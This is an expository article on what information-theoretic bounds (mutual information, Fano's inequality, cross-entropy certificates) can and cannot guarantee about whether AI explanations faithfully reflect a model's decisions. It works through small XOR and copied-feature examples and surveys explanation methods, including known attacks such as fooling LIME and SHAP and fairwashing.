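# What information-theoretic guarantees can and cannot say about explanation faithfulness

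## What would it mean to guarantee that an explanation is faithful?

An explanation of an AI system's decision is an account, meant for people, of why the system produced its output. For a model that scores loan applications, it might be a list of the applicant's details, each with a number for how much it counted toward the score. For an image classifier, it might be a patch of the image, and for a language model, a few paragraphs of reasoning written before the answer. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model's output depended on, whether or not it sounds convincing.

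Faithfulness is hard to check because nobody can simply read a large model's reasons from its internals. One line of research instead tries to prove guarantees using information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty and communication. A typical guarantee would be that an explanation carries at least a certain number of bits of information about the decision. Such a guarantee can hold even when the explanation is not faithful.

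### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. For example, a developer could train a second program on explanations that people wrote and have it produce a text for each of a model's decisions. The texts would tend to sound right, but nothing would tie them to what the model did. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to give a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

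Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking people to rate explanations for faithfulness cannot work, because anyone able to tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Comparing explanations with a human-written answer key fails for a related reason, since explanations score well when they match the reasons people would have had. Improved user performance is also weak evidence of faithfulness. Suppose a system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users will trust the model more when they see highlighted words and will do better at their task, even though every highlight is arbitrary.

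Jacovi and Goldberg also found no consistent formal definition of faithfulness in the literature. They doubted that any explanation would be faithful in full, because an explanation approximates the process it describes and so loses something, and they asked for a graded notion instead. The problem has not gone away. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem, which researchers approach through proxies whose verdicts can vary with the task and the model. (The word also has an unrelated use. In work on hallucination, as *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) points out, it often means that an output sticks to what the user supplied.)

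### Why researchers wanted proofs

Popular explanation methods can be manipulated, so proxies that might suffice for merely imprecise methods are not good enough. LIME and SHAP, two of the best known, score each feature of an input by altering the input and measuring how the output changes. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built classifiers that decided on race alone, then wrapped each one in code that recognised the altered inputs and applied a harmless rule to them. In the attack on LIME, the disguised classifier made exactly the same decisions on real cases as the original, yet on a dataset of criminal defendants, LIME ranked an irrelevant feature first in every test case. The corresponding attack on SHAP pushed race out of first place in 84% of cases.

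Other methods measure a feature's importance using the network's gradients, which describe how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in each part of the input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) summarises constructions in which a nearly invisible change to the input rearranges the explanation these methods give but barely changes the prediction. Someone can also hide an unfair model behind a substitute that makes similar predictions and has fair-looking explanations, a practice called "fairwashing". *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reviews proofs that fairwashing remains possible even when the auditor can see the predictions, as long as the auditor relies on after-the-fact explanations.

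Some of these attacks can be detected. In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) test an explanation by how well the features it ranks highest predict the model's output on real data. Their test detected a fairwashing attack of this kind every time, but detecting a known attack doesn't rule out others. In *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2024) want guarantees because the usual methods rely on heuristics whose success nobody can verify, while exact formal methods take exponential time on neural networks.

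### Notation, and information on two fair bits

X is the input, f is the model, and f(X) is the model's output. Y is the true label, the answer a perfect model would give, and E is the explanation. Inputs come from some distribution, such as the applications a bank receives, so X is random, and so are f(X), Y and E. *A Formal Approach to Explainability* (Wolf, Galanti and Hazan, 2019) uses much the same setup but adds the model's internal representation, written Z here, which is the set of values the model computes between input and output.

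For a running example, let X consist of two fair bits, X1 and X2: independent coin flips that each come up 0 or 1. (A bit is also the unit of information, for reasons that the first definition makes plain.)

The entropy of a variable A is the average uncertainty about its value, H(A) = Σ p(a) log₂(1/p(a)), where the sum runs over A's possible values a. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, the pair (X1, X2) has 2 bits, and a coin that always lands the same way has 0.

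Conditional entropy, H(A|B), is the average uncertainty about A that remains after learning B. Knowing X1 leaves 1 of the pair's 2 bits of uncertainty, all of it about X2, so H(X2|X1) = 1.

Mutual information, I(A;B) = H(A) − H(A|B), is how much knowing B reduces uncertainty about A. Between X1 and X2 it is 1 − 1 = 0 bits, and between the pair and X1 it is 2 − 1 = 1 bit. Conditional mutual information, I(A;B|C) = H(A|C) − H(A|B,C), is how much B adds about A for someone who already knows C. The full pair adds 1 bit about X1 for someone who knows X2 and nothing for someone who knows X1.

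Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far a belief Q lies from the true distribution P: D(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) log₂(P(a)/Q(a)). It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two agree. Suppose someone believes that the pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11 have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, when each really has 1/4. The four logarithms are −1, 0, 1 and 1, so the divergence is their average, 1/4 bit.

Cross-entropy is a predictor's average log loss, which is the average of log₂(1/Q(a)) when the values follow P. For the same mistaken belief it is (1 + 2 + 3 + 3)/4 = 2.25 bits, the true entropy of 2 plus the divergence of 0.25. Cross-entropy always equals entropy plus divergence, and divergence is never negative, so a predictor's cross-entropy never falls below the entropy of what it predicts, or below the conditional entropy if the predictor sees some evidence first. This bound is useful in practice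 because engineers can measure a predictor's log loss on data but rarely know the true entropy.

Mutual information is itself a divergence between the joint distribution of two variables and the one they would have if they were independent, as Scarlett and Cevher (2019) note in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*. For example, the joint distribution of X1 and an exact copy of it puts probability 1/2 on each of 00 and 11. If the two were independent, each of the four pairs would have probability 1/4, so the divergence is 1 bit.

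Suppose a model takes the two bits as input and computes f(X) = X1 XOR X2, which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match. X2 is a fair coin flip, and the output equals X2 when X1 is 0 and its opposite when X1 is 1, so the output is a fair coin flip whatever the value of X1. X1 alone therefore carries 0 bits about the output, and by symmetry so does X2. Together they determine the output and carry 1 bit about it. Conditional mutual information captures this joint effect: I(X1; f(X) | X2) = 1. A method that ranked features one at a time by their mutual information with the output would give both a score of zero, even though the output depends on both.

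### Two inequalities

By the data-processing inequality, processing cannot add information. If C depends on A only through B, written A → B → C, then I(A;C) ≤ I(A;B). So if a reader sees only the explanation E and makes a guess G at the model's output f(X), then I(f(X);G) ≤ I(f(X);E). Suppose the explanation of the XOR model shows X1 exactly and a noisy copy of X2 that is wrong 11% of the time. This explanation carries 1 − h(0.11) ≈ 0.5 bits about the output, where h(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. No reader's guess can carry more information about the output than that.

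Fano's inequality converts remaining uncertainty into a minimum error rate. If A has k possible values and the guess G is wrong with probability p, then H(A|G) ≤ h(p) + p log₂(k − 1). Scarlett and Cevher explain the inequality with two questions whose answers determine A. The first is whether the guess is right, and its answer carries at most h(p) bits. The second, needed only if the guess is wrong, is which of the other k − 1 values is correct. With two possible outputs, the last term is zero. The reader of the smudged explanation has at least 0.5 bits of uncertainty left, so h(p) is at least 0.5 and the reader errs at least 11% of the time. A reader who takes the XOR of the two displayed bits errs exactly that often.

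For explanations, Fano's inequality is usually more useful for converting a reader's accuracy, which can be measured, into a lower bound on the information the explanation carries. If a reader guesses an evenly split yes-or-no output from the explanation and is right 99% of the time, Fano's inequality limits the remaining uncertainty about the output to h(0.01) = 0.08 bits. By the data processing inequality, the explanation must then have carried at least 0.92 bits about the output.

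### Information about what?

An explanation can carry information about the true label Y, about the output f(X), or about the internal values Z. A bound on the information it carries about one of these is not a bound on the information it carries about the others.

Suppose the correct label is X1 and the XOR model is a bad model of it. Revealing only X1 as the explanation gives 1 bit of information about the label and 0 bits about the model's output. If a model is accurate, its output usually matches the label, so the distinction matters less. It still matters when the model makes a mistake, which is often when people most want an explanation.

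Two programs can also produce the same outputs while computing different internal values. One program can compute XOR by comparing the two bits. Another can check whether at least one bit is 1, check whether both are, and combine the answers. The outputs agree on every input, so an explanation that depends only on the input and the output carries the same information about the output for both programs. But if all four inputs are equally likely, a person who knows the second program's output still has half a bit of uncertainty about one of its internal values, whether both bits were 1. Real models can differ internally in this way too. Rawal and colleagues discuss sets of models that make similar predictions although their internal mechanisms differ, including in whether they use protected features.

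Mutual information is also an average over a chosen distribution of inputs, so it changes with the distribution even when the model stays the same. If X2 is 1 in only one case in a hundred, the XOR output nearly always equals X1, and the information that X1 alone gives about the output rises from 0 bits to 0.92. An explanation that shows only X1 then scores well on average, but it leads the reader to the wrong output whenever X2 is 1.

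We also can't tell from mutual information which way causation runs, since I(A;B) = I(B;A). An explanation that merely restates the result, such as "the bank refused the loan because the applicant did not qualify", carries all the information there is about the output but gives no clue to what led to the refusal. It still gets the highest possible score. This contradicts an entry in a catalogue of explanation metrics from DFKI, the German research centre for AI, which argues that because mutual information is symmetric, a high score indicates that the explanation reflects and covers the model's relevant reasoning. Researchers have therefore looked for sharper conditions, such as sufficiency (the explanation alone determines the output) and necessity (the output changes or becomes uncertain without it).

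### What makes a statement a guarantee

A guarantee is a bound on a specific quantity that holds under stated assumptions. If it rests on measurements, it also needs a confidence level, because a finite sample can be unrepresentative by chance.

Wäldchen and colleagues give a quantitative lower bound, which they believe is the first of its kind, on the mutual information between the features a selector shows and the true class, averaged over a data distribution. The bound therefore concerns the true class Y, not the classifier's output f(X). They derive it from how well a classifier performs on features chosen by a helpful selector and on features chosen by an adversarial one, both of which can be measured on test data. It requires assumptions about the relative strength of the two selectors and about how features correlate within each class.

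A much smaller guarantee shows how the parts fit together. Suppose a reader sees explanations for 1,000 inputs, drawn independently from the distribution of interest, and correctly guesses the model's yes-or-no output every time. With 95% confidence, the reader's true error rate is below 0.3%, since at any higher rate a perfect run would happen less than 5% of the time. If the model's outputs split evenly between yes and no, Fano's inequality then implies that the mutual information between E and f(X) is at least 0.97 bits. This guarantee no longer holds if the test inputs were not independent draws, or if the model is used on a different population. It also may not be what a human overseer needs, because an explanation that only restated the output would pass the test without an error.

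## How are sufficiency and necessity expressed as information, and which can be certified?

Conditional entropy gives exact definitions of both sufficiency and necessity. Let E be the explanation and R the rest of the input. E is sufficient to the extent that H(f(X)|E), the uncertainty about f(X) after seeing only E, is low. E is necessary, in the informational sense, to the extent that H(f(X)|R), the uncertainty about f(X) after seeing only R, is high.

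Sufficiency and necessity can each hold without the other. In the XOR model, neither bit alone carries any information about the output, so X1 is not sufficient, but it is as necessary as a feature can be.

A condition that sounds stricter than sufficiency is screening off, which requires that the input has nothing more to tell about the output once the explanation is known. The shortfall from screening off is I(f(X);X|E), which by definition equals H(f(X)|E) − H(f(X)|X,E). A deterministic model always gives the same output for the same input, so the second term is zero and

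I(f(X);X|E) = H(f(X)|E).

For a deterministic model, then, perfect sufficiency and screening off are the same condition, and H(f(X)|E) is the number of bits about the output that the explanation leaves out. The same step works for necessity. If E and R together make up the input, then I(f(X);E|R) = H(f(X)|R), which is the information the explanation adds about the output when the rest of the input is already known. If the model is itself random, such as a language model that samples its words, H(f(X)|E) is only an upper bound on what the explanation omits, because it also includes the model's randomness.

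### A certificate for sufficiency

An auditor can't compute H(f(X)|E) directly for a large model, but can bound it from above by training a predictor that takes only the explanation E as input and gives a probability for each possible output. The predictor's cross-entropy on new inputs is never below H(f(X)|E), so a low loss proves that E leaves little uncertainty about the model's output. The predictor doesn't have to resemble the model, and a poor one only loosens the bound. The auditor doesn't need labelled data, because the model supplies the outputs to predict.

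A predictor has infinite loss if it gives probability zero to an output that then occurs, and a finite test set can easily miss a rare case of this kind. If the predictor is clipped so that it never gives any output a probability below some floor, the loss on a single case is at most a known value, F. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) states the standard confidence interval for this situation. With N independent test cases, the true cross-entropy lies within F·√(ln(2/δ)/2N) of the test average with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the shape of the distribution.

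Suppose the output is yes or no, the floor is 0.01 and there are 10,000 test cases. The largest possible loss is log₂(100) ≈ 6.6 bits, and at 95% confidence the margin is 0.09 bits. If the predictor's average loss is 0.10 bits, the explanation leaves out at most 0.19 bits. If the outputs also split evenly between yes and no, the output contains 1 bit of information, and the explanation carries at least 0.81 bits of it.

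A floor of 0.1 halves the margin, but even a perfect predictor then loses 0.15 bits on every case, and the best bound it could certify is 0.20 bits. The best possible bound is 0.14 bits with a floor of 0.001 and 0.10 bits with a floor of 0.01. The auditor must also fix the predictor before looking at the test set. Trying 20 predictors on the same test cases and reporting the best one raises the required margin from 0.09 to 0.12 bits.

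### From accuracy to information and back

Accuracy can stand in for log loss when the output is yes or no and splits evenly. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, set out a two-sided relation for this case. If the evidence carries I bits about the answer, then the accuracy of the best possible reader satisfies

(1 + I)/2 ≤ accuracy ≤ 1 − h⁻¹(1 − I),

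where h⁻¹(u) is the error rate, between 0 and 1/2, whose binary entropy is u. The upper limit is Fano's inequality for two equally likely answers. The lower limit comes from the shape of h. Each value of the explanation leaves the best reader with some error probability p, which is at most 1/2, and some uncertainty h(p), which is at least 2p. The average uncertainty is therefore at least twice the average error.

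With I = 0.5 bits, the best reader predicts the output correctly between 75% and 89% of the time. A 0.5-bit explanation allows 75% accuracy if it shows the output half of the time and is blank otherwise, and 89% if it always shows an output but shows the wrong one 11% of the time. Conversely, if the best possible accuracy is 90%, the explanation carries between 0.53 and 0.80 bits.

Log loss is the better certificate when the reader's confidence varies from case to case. For the explanation that is blank half the time, a well-calibrated predictor has a log loss of 0.5 bits, which certifies the full 0.5 bits of information (ignoring the sampling margin), while its 75% accuracy certifies only 0.19 bits.

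The relation applies to the best possible reader, but an auditor only has a trained one. If a trained reader is right 90% of the time, the best reader is right at least that often, so the lower bound of 0.53 bits still holds. The upper bound of 0.80 bits is no longer guaranteed, because a better reader might extract more information.

### Why necessity is harder to certify

Necessity has this problem. To certify it, an auditor needs a lower bound on H(f(X)|R), but a predictor trained on R gives only an upper bound. A high loss may mean that R contains little information about the output or that the predictor is bad. If R contained the output in encrypted form, any ordinary predictor would do no better than chance, yet H(f(X)|R) would be zero and the explanation would not be necessary.

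A lower bound on entropy limits how well any model, however powerful, can predict the data. McAllester and Stratos prove that no method valid for every distribution can, except with small probability, guarantee more than about ln(2kN²) nats of entropy from N samples, where a larger k makes the exceptions rarer. For 10,000 samples and k = 100, the limit is about 34 bits, even if the true entropy is in the thousands. The proof replaces the rare values of a distribution with a limited number of equally likely ones. If no rare value appears twice in the sample, the sample looks the same under both distributions, so the guarantee must also hold for the one with less entropy.

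That ceiling doesn't matter for a yes-or-no output, which has at most 1 bit of entropy. But if no two test cases share the same R, as with photographs or continuous measurements, the sample is equally consistent with R determining the output and with the output being a coin flip given R.

There are two ways around this, and both have drawbacks. If all the variables take few values, every combination recurs and two-sided intervals exist. By the first formula in *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (2013), about 265,000 samples are enough to estimate the information between two yes-or-no variables to within 0.1 bits at 95% confidence. Replacing one of the variables with a set of ten yes-or-no features raises that to about 195 million. These are worst-case numbers, which the paper improves on by using the observed frequencies, but they show how quickly the required number of samples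 grows.

The other way is available when the auditor can run the model. The auditor holds R fixed, draws many alternatives for the content of E, and checks whether the output changes. This gives evidence of uncertainty only if the alternatives come from the true distribution of E given R, and for images or text that means trusting a generative model.

### A copied feature

A sufficient explanation can be unfaithful, which limits the value of certifying sufficiency. We can add a third bit, X3, that always equals X1 to the running example, and use a new model that reads only X1, so f(X) = X1. An explanation that shows X3 leaves no uncertainty about the output (H(f(X)|X3) = 0), so it is perfectly sufficient and would pass the cross-entropy test with any amount of data. But it is unfaithful, because the model never reads X3.

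Necessity doesn't help here. A reader can get the output from either X1 or X3, so neither copy is necessary in the informational sense. A search for single necessary features would find none, although the output depends entirely on X1. Only the pair of X1 and X3 is necessary, since X2 alone leaves a full bit of uncertainty about the output.

Someone might exploit this when a sensitive feature is perfectly correlated with a harmless one, a case that *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) considers. Shapley values divide the credit for a prediction among features, as game theory divides a joint payoff among players. If the method fills in missing features according to their distribution given the known ones, the two features should get equal credit. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) has an example in which filling in features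 this way gives a large share of the credit to a feature the model ignores. In its diabetes task, the linear model ignored seven of the ten variables, and an alternative method, BShap, gave those seven no credit.

*Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that when a method fills in removed features from their distribution given the kept ones, the average loss in predicting the model's output measures the mutual information between the kept features and that output, up to a constant. The paper finds precise connections to information theory only under this kind of removal, but acknowledges that it can also make features appear important even if the model doesn't use them.

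Distinguishing X1 from X3 requires an intervention. The output flips when X1 changes and X3 is held fixed, but not when X3 changes and X1 is held fixed. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) defends this approach by treating the model's inputs as causes of its output. It separates a person's real characteristics from the numbers the program receives, so an auditor can change a number without asking what would have to change in the person.

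*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) adds that interventional and observational credit agree when the features are independent, and that otherwise the choice between them depends on the purpose. A scientist looking for the genes behind a disease may want to credit correlated genes that a sparse model skipped, while an overseer who wants to know what the model used does not.

Recent work defines necessity and sufficiency directly by intervention. *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity* (2026) calls a region of inputs a sufficient but unnecessary cause if moving the input into it produces the outcome, but inputs outside it can also produce the outcome. *Beyond Sufficiency* (2026), on time series, scores an explanation by the probability that keeping only the selected parts preserves the prediction and removing them changes it. In the copied-feature example, if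 fresh coin flips replace whatever is removed, X3 scores 0 and X1 scores 1/2, because replacing X1 changes the output half the time.

### Reasons that hold for every completion

A separate line of work starts from logic. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) defines a local sufficient reason for an input x as a set of features S such that fixing S to its values in x keeps the output the same, whatever values the other features take. A contrastive reason is a set of features whose values can be changed in a way that changes the output.

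Suppose a model outputs 1 if either of two bits, X1 and X2, is 1. For the input (1,1), each bit is a sufficient reason by itself. For (0,0), only the two bits together are sufficient. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) calls a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient reason and necessary if it belongs to all of them. For (1,1), both bits are therefore relevant and neither is necessary, while for (0,0) both are necessary. This definition of "necessary" is purely logical and doesn't involve probabilities.

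The strict definition classifies the copied feature correctly. If X3 is fixed and everything else can vary, changing X1 can change the output, so X1 is a sufficient reason and X3 is not. This result depends on testing the model on inputs where X1 and X3 differ, which never occur in the data. Because a reason must hold for every combination of values, however unrealistic, reasons can grow too large to be informative.

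The usual relaxation requires only that the output stay the same with probability at least δ when the other features vary. In Bassan and colleagues' version, the other features are drawn from their distribution conditional on the fixed ones. The copied feature X3 is then a sufficient reason with δ = 1, because X1 always agrees with it. If the distribution treats the features as independent, fixing X3 preserves the output with probability only 1/2. The choice of distribution therefore determines whether a feature that the model ignores can be a probabilistic sufficient reason.

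A global version averages the local probability over all inputs, and it is closely related to conditional entropy. The average is the chance that two inputs with the same values on S get the same output. For a yes-or-no output, if that chance is 95%, then H(f(X)|X_S) lies between 0.10 and 0.32 bits, where X_S stands for the features in S. (This follows because h(p) is at least 4p(1 − p) and at most the square root of that.)

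### Asking for both at once

*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) combines sufficiency and necessity in one optimisation problem. It measures both using the model's average prediction rather than in bits. A set of features is ε-sufficient if fixing those features and averaging over the others gives a prediction within ε of the original. It is ε-necessary if fixing the other features and averaging over the set gives a prediction within ε of the baseline, which is the model's average prediction with no features fixed.

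The combined problem is to find a small set that minimises α times the sufficiency gap plus (1 − α) times the necessity gap. A set with a total of ε is ε/α-sufficient and ε/(1 − α)-necessary. For example, if α = 1/2 and the total is 0.05, neither gap exceeds 0.10.

The experiments show how much a sufficient set can miss. On brain scans with several haemorrhages, sufficient sets marked one or two of them but never all, because one was enough for the model's prediction. Necessary sets covered at least part of every haemorrhage. In a test on 20 scans, none of the standard explanation methods found necessary sets. On photographs of faces, the sufficient set for "smiling" was just the mouth. When the researchers hid the mouth and had a generative model fill it in, the new face still smiled every time, because the eyes and dimples still indicated a smile. The necessary set also included the eyes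 and dimples, and when the researchers hid the whole set, half of the generated faces had no smile.

This approach also depends on the reference distribution. In the copied-feature example, the combined problem selects X1 and X3 under the true conditional distribution. This pair is both sufficient and necessary, but it includes a bit that the model doesn't read. If the reference distribution treats the features as independent, the combined problem selects X1 alone. The paper interprets its sets as statements about conditional independence, which only the conditional version supports, and it leaves the choice between reference distributions to future work.

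### Which reasons can a computer find?

The full set of features is always a sufficient reason but a useless one, so the question is how hard it is to find a small one. A sufficient reason is subset-minimal if removing any of its features makes it insufficient, and smallest if no other sufficient reason has fewer features. An NP-hard problem cannot be solved in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

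| Sufficient reason | Single decision tree | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Local, every completion, subset-minimal | polynomial time | hard for tree ensembles |
| Local, every completion, smallest | NP-hard | hard for tree ensembles and neural networks |
| Local, probability δ, subset-minimal | NP-hard, even with independent features | NP-hard for tree ensembles and neural networks, even on a fixed dataset |
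| Global, probability δ, subset-minimal | polynomial time with independent features | polynomial time for any model that runs in polynomial time, on a fixed dataset |

The last row is Bassan and colleagues' main new result, and it is surprising that explaining a model in general should be easier than explaining one decision. The reason is that, on average, showing more features never hurts. For one particular input it can. In the model that outputs 1 if either bit is 1, take the input (0,1). With nothing fixed, the output is 1 with probability 3/4. Fixing X1 = 0 lowers that to 1/2, and fixing both bits raises it to 1. Averaged over all inputs, the score instead rises steadily, from 0.625 to 0.75 to 1. (Entropy behaves in the same way: a single piece of evidence can increase uncertainty, but evidence cannot do so on average.)

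A simple algorithm can exploit this by starting with all the features and repeatedly removing the one that matters least, as long as the score stays above δ. When it cannot remove any single feature, it cannot remove any group either, so the result is subset-minimal. In the local case, removing a group may keep the score above δ even when removing any one of its members alone does not.

Finding the smallest global reason is harder, but for neural networks and tree ensembles, with a fixed dataset and independent features, a greedy algorithm finds one whose size is within a constant factor of the minimum. No polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any bounded approximation factor for the smallest local reason unless P = NP, even if the dataset has one row. Bassan and colleagues show that for some models, the number of subset-minimal global reasons grows exponentially with the number of features,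 so two auditors could give different but equally valid accounts of the same model.

Models that look simple can be hard to explain. Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, study the strict definitions and find that even subset-minimal reasons are hard to compute for decision lists and decision sets. These models consist of if-then rules, and the problem is hard even when every rule is short. For ensembles of trees, it becomes manageable if there are few trees and each is small. Their global reasons differ from those in the table. Each is a rule that guarantees one class, such as "every applicant with a recent default is refused", rather than a set of features that works for all inputs.

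The result for any model on a fixed dataset can count a feature as sufficient even when the model ignores it. The algorithm only has to run the model once on each row and then compare rows that share the same values, so the model's complexity doesn't matter. But if a bank's data record income to the cent and no two applicants have the same income, then income alone identifies the row. Income therefore gets a perfect score as a global sufficient reason for every possible model, including one that doesn't use it. The cross-entropy certificate avoids this problem because its predictor has to do well on applicants it has never seen.

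## How do methods pick explanations by mutual information, and what do they promise?

A developer can use the cross-entropy bound to choose an explanation, as well as an auditor using it to check one. The developer trains two networks together, one to select features and one to predict the model's output from them, until the prediction loss is small. Other methods add noise to the model's internal values, use a series of questions or remove parts of a graph. All of these methods aim to optimize mutual information, but few give a bound on it, and some measure information about the true label instead of the model's output.

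### Choosing k features

*Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) trains a selector to show the k features of each input that carry the most information about the model's output, where the user chooses k. The selector maximises I(X_S; f(X)), where X_S now stands for the features it shows. In the ideal case, the best selector shows whichever k features give the lowest expected log loss to a reader who knows the exact probability of each output given those features.

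Nobody can compute those probabilities for a large model, so a second network, the predictor, estimates them. This step keeps a real bound, the same one that certifies sufficiency:

I(X_S; f(X)) ≥ H(f(X)) − (the predictor's cross-entropy).

Since the two networks train together, though, the choice of features can itself come to carry the answer.

The next step uses a heuristic, because gradient training needs quantities that change smoothly and a feature is either shown or not. The selector scores the features, adds random noise to the scores and turns them into weights between 0 and 1, with nearly all the weight on one feature. It does this k times, keeps each feature's largest weight and multiplies the features by these weights. After training, the method drops the noise and shows the k features with the highest scores.

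The training loss therefore does not certify the explanations that users see. During training, the predictor still receives a feature multiplied by a weight of 0.01, but the final explanation leaves that feature out. To get a certificate, a developer has to freeze the selector and measure a predictor's loss on new inputs with only the k selected features visible.

The method was the best or among the best at finding the relevant features on four synthetic tasks where those features were known, including a noisy XOR. Chen and colleagues also used it to pick ten words from each movie review in a set that averaged 231 words per review. With all the other words blanked out, a sentiment classifier made the same prediction as on the full review 90.8% of the time. People who saw only the ten words agreed with the classifier on 84.4% of reviews, excluding those they found neutral.

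Although a review with most of its words blanked out is unlike anything in the classifier's training data, the classifier's accuracy when given only the ten words is still a valid basis for a lower bound on the information they carry. If its verdicts split evenly, the words carry at least 0.56 of the verdict's 1 bit (ignoring the sampling margin). This bound concerns only average sufficiency. In the copied-feature example, with k = 1, nothing in the method favors X1 over the copy that the model ignores.

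A follow-up, *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Personalized Explainable Machine Learning* (2020), conditions the mutual information on what the user already knows, so information that users could have worked out themselves does not raise an explanation's score.

### Adding noise to the activations

Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, measure information inside an image classifier. They pick a middle layer and replace each of its values, or activations, R with

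Z = λR + (1 − λ)ε,

where ε is random noise with the same mean and variance as R. If λ is 1, the activation passes unchanged, and if λ is 0, only noise gets through. For each image, an optimiser looks for the values of λ that minimise the classification loss plus β times an information cost, where β sets the price of information. The information cost is the divergence between the distribution of Z given R and pure noise, added up over all the activations.

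Averaged over images, this divergence is an upper bound on I(R;Z). Computing I(R;Z) exactly would require the true distribution of Z, which is intractable, so Schulz and colleagues substitute a normal distribution in which all the activations are independent. Real activations are not independent, but the substitution can only make the estimate too high, because the excess is also a divergence and so cannot be negative. For example, if a normally distributed activation always has λ = 1/2, the bound is 0.64 bits and the true value is 0.5. Adding a second activation that duplicates the first doubles the bound to 1.28 bits but raises the true value only to 0.79.

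To draw the heatmap, the method adds up the bits at each location in the layer and stretches the result to the size of the image, which gives a map in bits per pixel. The stretching is a heuristic, as are the blurring of the mask, the ten optimisation steps and the choice of β, which Schulz and colleagues tuned on a benchmark.

They promise that regions with a score of zero are not necessary for the network's prediction. This means only that the noisy network can make the prediction without them. They point out that the original, noise-free network may still use the information in those regions. Suppose a model outputs 1 if either of two bits, X1 and X2, is 1, and the input is (1,1). The optimiser can replace X1 with noise and keep X2, so X1 scores zero even though the model reads both bits.

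Their abstract extends the guarantee to regions scored close to zero, which doesn't follow. At their preferred setting for ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the bound on information averages about 0.1 per activation in a layer of about 400,000. It therefore allows tens of thousands of bits through, when identifying one of 1,000 classes takes only 10. A region with a tiny share of the total could still contain enough information to identify the class. The guarantee also applies to activations, not pixels. Each activation depends on a patch of the image, so information from a pixel at a zero-scored location can reach the output through neighbouring activations.

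The method can target either the true label or the model's decision, depending on which one the classification loss uses. Schulz and colleagues probably used the true label, since ResNet-50's reported accuracy rose from 76.0% to 98.4% after they fitted the masks. Masks that preserved the model's own decisions would have left accuracy near 76%. For a misclassified image, a map fitted to the true label shows evidence for the correct answer rather than for the model's mistake.

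In one test, 62% of the highest-scoring pixels fell inside a box drawn around the object, compared with 47% for the best rival method on the same network. I am wary of treating this as evidence of faithfulness, though.

 A network may recognise a locomotive by the tracks under it, and a faithful map would then do badly on this test.

In the 2025 successor, *Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues no longer measure importance in bits. They work on CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. They object that random noise makes bottleneck maps vary from run to run, that the maps depend heavily on β, and that a divergence is never negative, so it cannot show evidence against a match. Their method multiplies all the activations by a single factor λ, lets the noise shrink to zero, and replaces the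 information about the target with CLIP's match score. An activation's importance is its contribution to the change in that score as λ goes from 0 to 1.

The contributions add up to the total change, can be negative and are the same on every run. On ImageNet, a large image collection, keeping only the text features that the method ranked highly gave a confidence-drop score of 0.42, against 2.60 for an earlier bottleneck method (lower is better). For image features the gap was smaller, 0.90 against 1.16. But without noise, scaling the activations removes no information, because anyone who knows λ can divide by it. The paper's bound on the information grows without limit as the noise shrinks. The method therefore provides a gradient-based score for the model's output, with no guarantee in bits.

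### Asking the most informative question next

*Variational Information Pursuit for Interpretable Predictions* (Chattopadhyay, Chan and colleagues, 2023) builds a new classifier instead of explaining an existing one. The user supplies a set of questions, such as 312 about the visible attributes of birds. At each step the method picks the question q with the largest I(q(X); Y | answers so far), where Y is the true label. It stops when the classifier is confident enough or further answers barely change its uncertainty. In one case it identified a Laysan albatross with more than 99% confidence after 14 questions.

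The classifier receives only the answers, so the list of questions and answers contains everything that the prediction depended on. Each question depends only on earlier answers, so the choice of question cannot leak anything else about the input. The design guarantees both properties, so neither needs a bound. They don't explain how the classifier, a neural network, weighs the answers, or where the answers come from. In *IP-CRR* (2025), which applies the method to chest radiology reports, a language model answers the questions, and the explanation doesn't show how it reaches its answers.

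An earlier version estimated the mutual information with a generative model and took 47 seconds per question on images of handwritten digits. The 2023 version takes 0.11 seconds. It trains one network to choose questions and another to classify, and minimises the divergence between the true label probabilities and the classifier's. This loss combines the uncertainty about the label that remains after the answers with the classifier's error in using them. Chattopadhyay and colleagues prove that at the exact optimum the method always selects the most informative question. Trained networks only approximate that optimum, and may select a less informative question whose answer the classifier uses more accurately.

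Even the exact method is greedy, since it looks only one question ahead. If the label is X1 XOR X2 and each question reveals one bit, a rule that stops when no single question is informative would stop before asking anything, even though two questions would determine the label.

Language models pose a further problem because their stated probabilities are often badly calibrated. Chan, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Information Pursuit for Interactively Guiding Large Language Models*, measure uncertainty by the size of a prediction set, a list of candidate answers calibrated to include the right one with, say, 90% probability. The average set size gives a loose upper bound on conditional entropy. For example, with 20 possible animals, 90% coverage and 100 calibration cases, the bound is about 1.04 bits even when every set contains a single animal.

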